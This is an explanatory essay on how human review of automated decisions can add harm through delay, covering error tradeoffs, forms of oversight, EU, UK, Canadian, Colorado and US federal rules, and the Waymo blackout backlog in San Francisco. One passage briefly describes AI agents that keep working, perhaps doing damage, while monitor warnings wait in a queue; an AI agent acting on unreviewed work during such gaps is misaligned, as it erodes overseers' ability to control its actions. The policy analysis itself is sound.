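# When human review of automated decisions increases harm through delay

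## What does it mean for human review to make automated decisions more harmful?

Human review of automated decisions means that a person checks what a computer system has decided or is about to do, and can change it. Banks use it for payments that software flags as fraud, hospitals for scans that an algorithm reads, welfare offices for claims that a program scores, and operators of driverless cars for situations the car cannot resolve. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a working definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), under which at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS gives most weight to real-time oversight, when a person can still stop an output before it takes effect.

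When a person must approve a system's decision before it takes effect, the review adds delay. Often this hardly matters, but *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a proposal for fitting oversight to risk, warns that review can get in the way of swift decisions in medical emergencies. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, describes a worst case for systems that combine people and machines, in which "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed".

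Review makes an automated decision more harmful, on balance, when three conditions hold together:

1. Harm accumulates while the decision waits.
2. The review takes long enough, measured against the speed of that harm, to matter.
3. The reviewer corrects too few of the system's errors, or errors too minor, to make up for the wait.

Human review makes automated decisions more harmful when waiting for review adds more harm than the review removes by reducing the expected harm from errors, compared with letting the system decide alone.

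Human review increases harm through delay only when waiting is harmful, the review is slow enough to matter, and the errors it catches don't make up for the wait. Software that ranks applicants for a job starting in six months can wait a week for a recruiter with almost no harm. A bleed on a brain scan gets worse by the minute, but a radiologist who answers within ten seconds adds almost no harm. And where the system is often wrong and the reviewer is good, the corrections can justify even a long and harmful wait.

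Human review makes automated decisions more harmful if the same system, acting without review, would cause less harm over many decisions. The comparison is with the same system because no perfect system is available. One patient who deteriorated while waiting for review, or one error that a reviewer caught, doesn't show whether a hospital should keep its review queue.

### Waiting has consequences of its own

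Events continue while a case waits for human review. A patient whose scan sits in a reading queue goes untreated, a self-driving car waiting for human help blocks traffic, and a claimant lives on whatever money she has. Whoever designed the process chose what happens during the wait, knowingly or not, even though a pending case can look like one in which nobody has acted yet.

What happens to a case during review can matter more than how long the review takes. Suppose a program flags a possible error in a benefit claim and a caseworker needs three weeks to look into it. If the office keeps paying in the meantime, it risks some overpayment. If it suspends the payments, the claimant goes three weeks without income, and so does every other claimant the program wrongly flagged.

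Human review adds harm through delay only when a useful action has to wait for it. Some people suffer during the wait without the review causing that suffering. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) mentions systems that select people for arrest and search, some of whom officers release after a human assessment. A faster assessment would spare them some of the suffering, but they would be worse off without one.

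### False positives and false negatives

An automated system can produce a false positive, where it acts or raises an alarm when it should not, or a false negative, where it fails to do so when it should.

Suppose a smoke detector in a warehouse can start the sprinklers only after a guard confirms that there is a fire. If burnt toast sets off the detector, the guard can cancel this false positive and save the stock from a soaking. If a fire smoulders where the detector can't sense it, the guard doesn't help with this false negative, because nothing prompts him to look. If the detector correctly signals a fire, the fire grows while the guard goes to check. If he then checks the wrong aisle and cancels the alarm, he turns a correct alarm into a false negative.

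A confirmation step of this kind can remove the system's false positives but not its false negatives. It also delays correct alarms and can produce new false negatives. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how often the detector is right and how much harm each kind of error does. The EDPS contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a clinic that misses a breast cancer, which may kill a patient.

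Lowering one of the two error rates tends to raise the other. As Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out, a system tuned to catch more cancerous lesions in photographs of skin will typically flag more harmless ones too. A designer who can count on a person to filter out false alarms can use a more sensitive detector, but more cases will then have to wait for that person.

London has a real example of a check like the guard's. Since 29 October 2024, its fire brigade has not sent crews to automatic alarms in most non-residential buildings between 7 am and 8.30 pm unless a person reports a fire. According to London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms policy*, automatic alarms accounted for 47,500 calls in 2025, about a third of all incidents the brigade attended. Fewer than one in a hundred automatic alarms from non-residential buildings turn out to be fires.

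According to Pugsley and Powell (2024) in *Unwanted Fire Call Signals (AFA)*, the internal report that recommended the change, crews spent some 23,500 staff hours a year on false positives, and fire engines had 127 collisions in about a year and a half while rushing to automatic alarms. The report weighed this against the risk from real fires for which the brigade had received only a single call, from the alarm. At weekends, within the hours of the policy, these fires made up 0.06 per cent of 86,405 calls over five years, or roughly fifty fires. Pugsley and Powell judged that risk very low. Their judgement relies on the assumption that most buildings have somebody on site during the day who can confirm a fire. Of the 261 people and organisations that answered the consultation, 30 per cent thought the change would increase risk.

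The exemptions follow the same logic. Crews still go without confirmation to homes, hospitals, care homes and hotels, and to any building at night. A confirming call may take a minute or two from an office at noon, but in a care home at 3 am everyone who could make the call may be asleep, and a fire would endanger the people inside.

False positives cause harm beyond wasted journeys. London Fire Brigade's *Managing and reducing false alarms* (2024) warns that people gradually lose confidence in an alarm that keeps going off when there is no fire, and may start to ignore it. Tolerating false alarms for the sake of speed may therefore slow the response to a real fire.

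### Four forms of review

How much delay a reviewer can cause depends on when they can act. Under prior approval, a person must agree before the automated decision takes effect. A veto window gives a person a fixed time to stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. In review after action, the decision takes effect at once and a person checks it later, on appeal or by sampling. Under supervision, a person watches the system as it runs and can step in.

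In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced this field's standard scale, which has ten levels of automation. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human.

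| Form of review | Level on the scale | While the person decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 5 | The action waits | The action does not happen |
| Veto window | 6 | The action waits, up to a time limit | The action goes ahead |
| Review after action | 7 to 9 | The action is already in force | The action stands |
| Supervision | Closest to 7 | The system carries on | The system carries on |

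Supervision fits the scale badly because the levels describe a single decision, while a supervisor watches a continuous process and can interrupt it halfway.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that the system acts when the reviewer doesn't respond, instead of waiting for approval. Electrical Contractor's *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification* describes an option like this for American fire alarms, in which staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge the first signal at the control panel and then 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system. If they don't respond properly, the alarm sounds automatically. Staff can therefore stop a false alarm before it sounds, while review delays a real one by at most a little over three minutes. The US fire-alarm code allows such a delay only with a detailed response plan and official approval, according to NFPA Journal (2022).

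Inagaki places a safety system for combat aircraft at the same level. The computer warns the pilot to pull up and, if the pilot does not respond, takes control and steers away from the ground. He also reports that he and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a simulation of an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the tasks, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. The simulation covered only one procedure, so it doesn't establish which level is best elsewhere, but it shows that the fastest level may not be the least taxing for the operator.

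More distant forms of oversight let decisions take effect without waiting for review, but they delay the correction of errors. The EDPS notes that when reviewers check only a sample of decisions already in force, the harm may have happened by the time they find an error, and people outside the sample may never get a remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise acknowledges that "over-the-loop" oversight, the most distant kind, copes with large volumes but "sees individual harm late". It recommends combining forms of oversight according to the stakes, with a person directly involved in decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

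### Four ways in which review does harm

The most obvious source of delay is the time a reviewer spends deciding. Someone has to open the file, look at the image and perhaps call a colleague. Reviewers who hurry catch fewer errors. The EDPS urges organisations to give reviewers enough time, which improves the check but lengthens the wait.

Decisions also wait in a queue before they are reviewed, and this wait can be much longer than the review itself. If one person does all the checks and each takes ten seconds, a decision with 360 others ahead of it waits an hour. Queues also tend to grow when delay does the most harm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes AI agents that keep working, and perhaps keep doing damage, until a person responds to a monitor's warning. A surge of warnings makes each response slower. Waymo's driverless taxis ran into a similar backlog during a San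 Francisco power cut in December 2025.

Sometimes nobody answers a request for review. The reviewer may have gone home, lost the connection or, in an example from Crootof, Kaminski and Price, be in the toilet. The harm then depends on the system's default, which is what it does without an answer. A safe default limits the harm, but if the default is to wait for approval, sprinklers can stay off during a fire because a guard did not pick up the phone. Doing nothing can be the safe choice, as when a suspicious bank transfer is left on hold, or the most dangerous one available, as with the sprinklers.

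Finally, a reviewer can overrule a correct output. This is the only one of the four that doesn't involve delay, since a guard who cancels a real fire alarm does the same damage however fast he decides. Wrong overrulings lower the quality of the check, which narrows the quality gap. If they outweigh the errors the reviewer corrects, the gap becomes negative and even instant review does harm.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

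The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer's only job is to catch mistakes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person involved, and error correction falls under only one of them. Some of the others are unflattering, such as protecting jobs or showing that somebody has done something. Arguments about rights rely mainly on three of these reasons.

One reason for human review is that somebody should be accountable for the decision. That is fair only if the reviewer has the power, information and time to decide. Otherwise they become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for an outcome they could not affect. A reviewer with two seconds per case provides little accountability, even if the rules clearly name them as responsible.

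A second reason for human review is dignity. On this view, letting a machine decide something important about a person treats them as an object, a bundle of data. The strong form of this argument requires a human to take part in the decision even if that doesn't improve the result. A weaker form requires only what a human can provide, such as attention to individual circumstances and a chance to be heard.

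That chance leads to contestability, the affected person's ability to learn the reasons for a decision and challenge it. Reasons may also affect whether people accept the outcome. Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which legal decisions seemed less legitimate the more AI was involved, although where the data came from mattered far more.

Not all of these purposes require the decision to wait. An official can explain a decision, or hear an appeal against it, after it has taken effect, if the effect is reversible. The strong form of the dignity argument does require a person to be involved beforehand, at least for decisions about people; as Crootof, Kaminski and Price observe, an incoming missile has no dignitary claim to a human decision. These purposes also do not justify every loss of performance. Crootof, Kaminski and Price call sacrificing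 accuracy for dignity "debatably worthwhile", and sacrificing it to have someone to blame "probably problematic".

The purpose of one of their nine roles is to slow decisions down. A regulator worried about high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, could require a person to approve each trade. The trades would lose most of their speed advantage, as the regulator intended. A calculation that treated every second of waiting as a harm would wrongly count this intended effect against the rule.

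## How do laws match human review to risk, and do they count delay?

Proportionality is the principle that a rule should be no stricter than the risk it addresses warrants. For example, a town might require an inspector to approve every new tower block but not every garden shed. The principle binds the European Union's legislature because the EU's founding treaty forbids measures that go further than their aims require. Judges who apply it usually ask, in order, whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder measure would achieve it as well, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit.

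Suppose a law required a bank clerk to confirm every payment before the bank's software released it. The rule would fail the first test if clerks confirmed every payment, including the wrong ones. It would fail the second if a check the next morning caught the same errors and the bank could still reverse the payments. It would fail the third if late wages and missed rent payments cost customers more than the corrections saved them. Delay matters in the second and third tests, so a full assessment of proportionality has to include it.

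Legislators can't carry out that assessment for every decision, so risk-based regulation sorts activities into classes by the harm they could do and attaches stricter duties to the higher classes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most alone. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

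### Precaution and the risks it creates

Supporters of strict rules often rely on the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, contains a weak form, which says that governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection where damage could be serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmental activists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precaution even before anyone has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

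A precautionary approach to automated decisions favours keeping human review until the system's operator has shown that it isn't needed. A faulty program repeats the same mistake in every similar case, whereas a careless clerk's mistakes affect only the cases he handles. Nobody knows in advance how often a new system will err in everyday use. By contrast, an agency that has always taken three weeks to decide a claim can estimate how much that delay harms claimants.

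Precautions create risks too. In *Risk versus Risk*, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener (1995) use "target risk" for the danger a measure is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for the danger it adds. Human review can produce all four types of tradeoff they distinguish, which depend on whether the two harms are of the same kind and whether they fall on the same people.

| | Harm to the same people | Harm to other people |
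|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: a second doctor protects a patient from a wrong diagnosis, but the patient gets worse while waiting for her | Risk transfer: the longer a doctor checks one scan, the longer the patients behind it in the queue go undiagnosed |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: a caseworker saves claimants from having to repay money later, but they can't pay the rent in the meantime | Risk transformation: London's rule on confirming fire alarms spares road users some collisions with fire engines, but firefighters may reach a burning building later |

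A hospital that studies only the patients whose scans a doctor rechecked will miss the harm to those who waited behind them.

In *Laws of Fear*, Cass Sunstein (2005) extends the argument to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any step that might do serious harm. The principle gives no guidance here because it forbids both requiring a person to approve every decision, which harms some people through delay, and having no review, which harms others through errors. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they overlook some risks, often the ones that come to mind less easily. For example, a patient's death in a queue is recorded as a death from the disease, so the delay is harder to blame than a program that wrongly refuses treatment. Medicines regulators face similar risks, since approving a harmful drug and holding back a good one can both lead to deaths.

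Sunstein still accepts precaution against catastrophes. This way of weighing one danger against another is called risk-risk analysis, and it has critics too. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz (2002) object that analysts look for the harmful side effects of regulation and neglect the helpful ones. Human review has helpful side effects, since a reviewer who notices that a program keeps misreading one form can get the program fixed for everyone who files that form later. A company that dislikes review can always point to some harm from delay, so it should have to show how large that harm is, just as a regulator should have to show that the review catches errors.

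Risk-risk analysis shows that the harm from waiting should be counted, but not how large that harm is in a given case. Where errors are irreversible and waiting does little harm, it supports prior approval, as precaution does. The two approaches differ where a late decision can do as much damage as a wrong one.

### Why urgent decisions attract more review

Most risk-based laws account for the harm a system could do by deciding wrongly, but not the harm of deciding late. A wrong decision can do irreparable harm when a program dispatches ambulances or advises a city on whether to let an owner demolish a historic building, so a risk-based law would require strict review of both programs. It would require none for a program that assigns collection days for garden waste. A law based only on the harm from wrong decisions treats the ambulance and the demolition alike, even though the demolition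 can wait a month and the ambulance can't wait five minutes.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk the systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances, fire engines or police, or triage emergency patients. According to the Act's preamble, they are high-risk because they make decisions in situations that are critical for people's lives and health. Because lives and health are at stake, these decisions also can't wait long.

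A high-risk label adds delay if it requires prior approval, but not if it requires only supervision or review after action. Whether a law causes delay therefore depends on what triggers review, when the review takes place, and whether urgency can change either.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state.

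None of this requires anyone to approve each output in advance. An ambulance service could let software send crews at once while a controller watches and redirects them if needed. The words "context of use" leave room to consider urgency, but the article doesn't mention urgency or specify how much weight it should have. A cautious ambulance service might add an approval step to protect itself from the regulator, and its patients would wait longer for help.

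The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

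In those fields a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception can remove the second check where an error would do great harm. The exception also depends on a legislature's judgement about a type of use, which need not take into account how urgent a particular case is. An officer looking for a suspect who is about to board a train may fall under the same rule as one going through last month's footage.

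The preamble does say that the two-person check should not cause unnecessary delays. It adds that one of the two people can be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system's log to record both checks. An EU law's preamble guides how its articles are read but can't override them.

Article 5 deals with urgency much more directly. It covers police use of live remote biometric identification in public places, which the Act allows only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. The police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In a justified emergency they may start without it, provided they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The authorisation covers the whole operation rather than each match, but the same approach of acting first in an emergency, with independent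 review afterwards, could work for single decisions.

Article 5 has applied since February 2025. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, but an amendment that year postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety certification, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### Automated decisions in European and British privacy law

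Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

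An organisation can therefore comply in two ways. It can involve a person before the decision, which takes the decision outside the article, or it can rely on an exception and offer review afterwards. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the person involved before the decision must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must do more than make a "token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice further limited this route in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

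The guidelines accept that routine human involvement can be impractical when there are too many cases. Their example is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for a job and may need software to draw up a shortlist. Article 22 contains no similar allowance for urgency, although a national law could authorise automated decisions in an urgent field.

The GDPR lets a hospital process an unconscious patient's health data to protect her vital interests. But Article 22 allows solely automated decisions that use such data only with explicit consent, which she can't give, or under a law based on substantial public interest. On a plain reading, then, a system that decided on her treatment alone would need such a law behind it, even if waiting for a doctor would endanger her.

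Under the GDPR, an organisation has one month to tell anyone who invokes Article 22 what it has done about their request, or three months if the case is complex or the requests are numerous. That wait may be tolerable for someone refused a credit card, but even one month is very long for someone locked out of the account they depend on to pay rent.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the article so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could then automate loan decisions without having to argue that a human process would be inadequate.

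Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may generally take such decisions, but they must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

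The British reform moves most review from before the decision to after it. People who get the right answer from the software no longer wait for a person to confirm it, but those who get the wrong answer have to notice the error and complain, and some will do neither. Whether the change reduces harm overall depends on how many wrong decisions go uncontested, because a short wait for everybody may be better than a permanent error for the few who don't know how to object.

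### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, matches human involvement to the stakes more closely than the European laws do. Before a department uses a system for administrative decisions, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system at one of four levels, according to its likely effects on people's rights, health or well-being, on economic interests and on the environment. These effects range from small, brief and reversible at level I to very large, permanent and irreversible at level IV.

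The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive therefore caps automation of higher-stakes decisions at level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where a person must approve the decision.

The questionnaire also produces a mitigation score for measures such as consultation and data quality checks. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points, the system's impact score is reduced by 15 per cent. This reduction could exempt a system near the boundary between levels II and III from the requirement for a human decision. That fits the principle of proportionality, because the department has reduced the risk that the rule addresses.

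The directive considers how long a decision's effects last, but gives no comparable role to how long the applicant can safely wait. A program that assesses applications for emergency housing money might well reach level III, because a wrongful refusal could leave a family homeless, with effects that are hard to reverse. An official would then have to make every final decision, including the approvals that the software got right, while the families waited. Letting the software approve applications and leaving refusals to an official would shorten that wait, but the requirement for a human decision depends on the system's level and applies to approvals and refusals alike.

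### Colorado's two acts

In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 24-205*, which explicitly addresses the danger of delay. The law would have required a company that used a high-risk AI system in a decision about someone's job, housing, loan, health care or similar opportunity to offer an appeal if the decision went against them, with human review if technically feasible. The company could have withheld the appeal if it was not in the consumer's best interest, including where "any delay might pose a risk to the life or safety" of that consumer.

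The exception is hard to apply as written. An appeal follows a decision and normally doesn't delay it. If software refuses a patient urgent treatment, the refusal endangers her, and withholding the appeal leaves the refusal in place. The exception makes more sense where an appeal would suspend a decision that protects the person who objects to it. For example, dispatch software might refuse to send a patient to the hospital she asked for because a nearer one can treat her sooner.

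The threshold was also low, since "any delay" that "might" pose a risk was enough. The law would then have removed the appeal, instead of letting the decision stand and holding the appeal later, as the EU does with emergency face recognition. Under a separate clause, every company would have remained free to take immediate steps to protect someone's life or physical safety, but a company relying on that clause would have had to prove that it applied.

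Colorado never implemented the 2024 act (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), so nobody found out how these provisions would work. In May 2026 the governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

Under the new act, a person can request human review of an adverse outcome, such as a refusal, a cut or much worse terms, if an automated system materially influenced the decision. The company must provide an opportunity for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence available, understand the main factors behind the system's output, and not simply default to that output.

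The 2026 act has no counterpart to the old exception for life and safety. It has less need of one, because review happens on request after the decision and doesn't delay a decision that has already taken effect. The phrase "commercially reasonable" limits review in a different way, by allowing a company to weigh its own burden. The act doesn't mention what the consumer loses while waiting, set a deadline for the review, or suspend the decision in the meantime.

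Long waits are therefore possible. The company has thirty days after an adverse decision to send an explanation and tell the person about the right to review. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (draft of 11 August 2026) includes the example of a subsidy for energy bills that an automated system helps to reduce or end. Unless another law protected the subsidy, a household could lose it weeks before learning of its right to a review, and then wait again for the reviewer.

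The act excludes many urgent decisions. Its definition of a consequential decision leaves out activities related to technologies for cybersecurity, fraud prevention and controls against money laundering. The act also exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees and, except in their role as employers, most health-care providers and insurers that fall under the federal health privacy law. In several of these fields, waiting for prior approval could be disastrous. For example, a bank can't stop a fraudulent transfer after the money has gone, and a firewall would be of little use if it had to wait for a person.

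But the 2026 act doesn't require prior approval, so the exclusions weren't necessary to keep these systems fast. They remove the right to a review afterwards, which would not have slowed the original action. The August draft gives closing a customer's bank account as an example of a decision that a company would have to explain. If the bank closed the account to prevent fraud, the exclusion may apply, and the customer may have no right to a human review under the act, even if the fraud software was wrong.

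#### The attorney general's rules

The 2026 act leaves important details to Colorado's attorney general, who must adopt rules before the act takes effect (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The rules went through an August draft and an interim draft dated 6 October before a public hearing on 26 October 2026.

The August draft would make it easier to ask for a review. Companies would have to accept requests at any hour, offer at least two ways to make them, and send instructions within 24 hours to anyone who asked for them by post or on a toll-free number. These provisions would help requests reach the company sooner, but the 24-hour limit applies only to sending the instructions.

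Another provision of the Colorado Department of Law's draft could lengthen the wait. If an application failed because information was missing, the company would have to tell the applicant what it needed, but could refuse to accept the information until the applicant requested human review. A job applicant who had left out a professional licence would then need a full review to supply it, and would join the same queue as people whose cases are harder to correct.

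Business groups wanted lighter rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the October draft's rule on human review went beyond the act. Crenshaw said the act requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. However, the act also sets several other conditions, including that the reviewer consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output. These conditions take time to satisfy, but without them a reviewer could meet the standard by approving everything.

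Crenshaw's objection to another part of the October draft is stronger. The draft would presume that a system's output had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had looked at the output and the decision matched it. A careful reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently would also trigger the presumption. Crenshaw argued that this removes a reason to have a person check decisions. The draft let companies rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Some presumption is defensible, since a person who always agrees with the machine may not be checking.

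California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, create the opposite incentive because they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a system is not covered if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A company whose system is covered must generally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human reviewer.

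A California company can therefore avoid these duties by having a qualified person review every decision. That may improve the decisions, but it also makes everyone wait, including people who would never have opted out or appealed. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive.

### US federal agencies and weapons

US guidance for civilian federal agencies comes closest to making risk-risk analysis a rule. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies work, issued memorandum M-25-21 on their use of AI. Agencies had a year to adopt its minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

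One of the practices is human oversight suited to the use. When a person can't step in at once, the memorandum relies on an "appropriate fail-safe" that minimises the risk of significant harm, which amounts to requiring a safe default. The memorandum also calls for timely human review for people harmed by a decision, but it doesn't define "timely" in days.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system if complying "would increase risks to safety or rights overall". The officer would therefore have grounds to drop an approval step if they could show that it caused more harm through delay than it prevented. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, based on an assessment of that system in its context, which guards against vague appeals to urgency. The officer can also waive a practice that would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency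 operations. That ground can cover harm to the public from delay, but an agency might equally use it for its own convenience.

For weapons, US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. New autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment.

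Certain defensive weapons can skip the senior officials' review when they are used to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive very fast or in overwhelming numbers. One example is a system that protects a crewed ship or a staffed base from incoming missiles. To qualify, the weapons must aim at objects rather than people, and a human operator must supervise them and be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

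The exception lifts a review that takes place long before any attack, when officials examine a type of weapon. It therefore saves no time in battle, and it does not permit leaving humans out when time is short. The time pressure explains why the directive accepts human supervision of these weapons once they are in use. Separately, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which addresses the delay caused by the approval process itself.

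The directive also covers cases where no operator can be reached. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has chosen, must not select new targets by itself if it loses its communications link. It therefore holds back by default and misses some legitimate targets. For a missile defence system protecting a crew, holding back could cause more deaths than firing, and the directive allows that system to keep firing under supervision.

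### The rules compared

In the table, a rule accounts for delay if the danger of waiting can change whether or when a review takes place. A deadline for the reviewer limits the wait but doesn't meet that test.

| Rule | What triggers review | When it happens | Does delay count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk use | While the system runs | Only implicitly, through "context of use" |
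| EU AI Act, two-person check | A match by remote biometric identification | Before anyone acts on the match | Not expressly; exceptions depend on proportionality, and the preamble warns against unnecessary delays |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Live biometric identification by police in public places | Before use, or requested within 24 hours in an emergency | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Before the decision, or afterwards on request under the contract and consent exceptions | No, but there is a deadline of one to three months for responding |
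| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Usually afterwards, on request | No |
| Canada's directive | Impact level III or IV | Before the decision | No |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 24-205 (never implemented) | A decision against the consumer | Afterwards, on appeal | Yes, if delay might endanger the consumer's life or safety |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | An adverse outcome that an automated system materially influenced | Afterwards, on request | No; several urgent fields are outside the act |
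| California's rules, as Zweifel-Keegan describes them | A significant decision without human involvement | Afterwards on appeal, unless the company offers an opt-out | No general exception for urgency |
| OMB M-25-21 | High-impact use by a federal agency | During use, and afterwards for people harmed | Yes, through fail-safes and waivers |
| Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | A new autonomous weapon | Before development and before deployment, with human judgement over its use | Yes, for defence against time-critical attacks and for urgent military need |

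## Why do waits for human review grow so suddenly?

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also asked a remote operator to confirm that it could go, and did not move until one answered. Operators usually answered promptly, but that evening they fell behind and cars stood still in the road.

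### The San Francisco blackout

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours its cars crossed dark junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume and operators took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which made the traffic jams worse. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or return them to depots.

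The city's figures come from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

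The 1,500 figure seems to count stops rather than cars. Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how many cars were waiting for an operator at a dark light.

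A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's emergency department called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) contrasts this with a state law that, from July 2026, requires driverless car operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

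A few days after the blackout, Waymo explained in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution". The checks had worked in smaller power cuts, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but a spike in requests created a backlog. At a California Public Utilities Commission hearing in January (*Prehearing Conference*, 2026), Waymo's lawyer said the company had designed the checks with a bias towards asking for confirmation.

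Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they send fewer requests. It has also set up alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At the January hearing, the company kept the number of stalled cars confidential, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the number three weeks later. In March, its representatives still declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, the ratio of remote operators to cars in service, or when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA. They did say that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, KQED reported.

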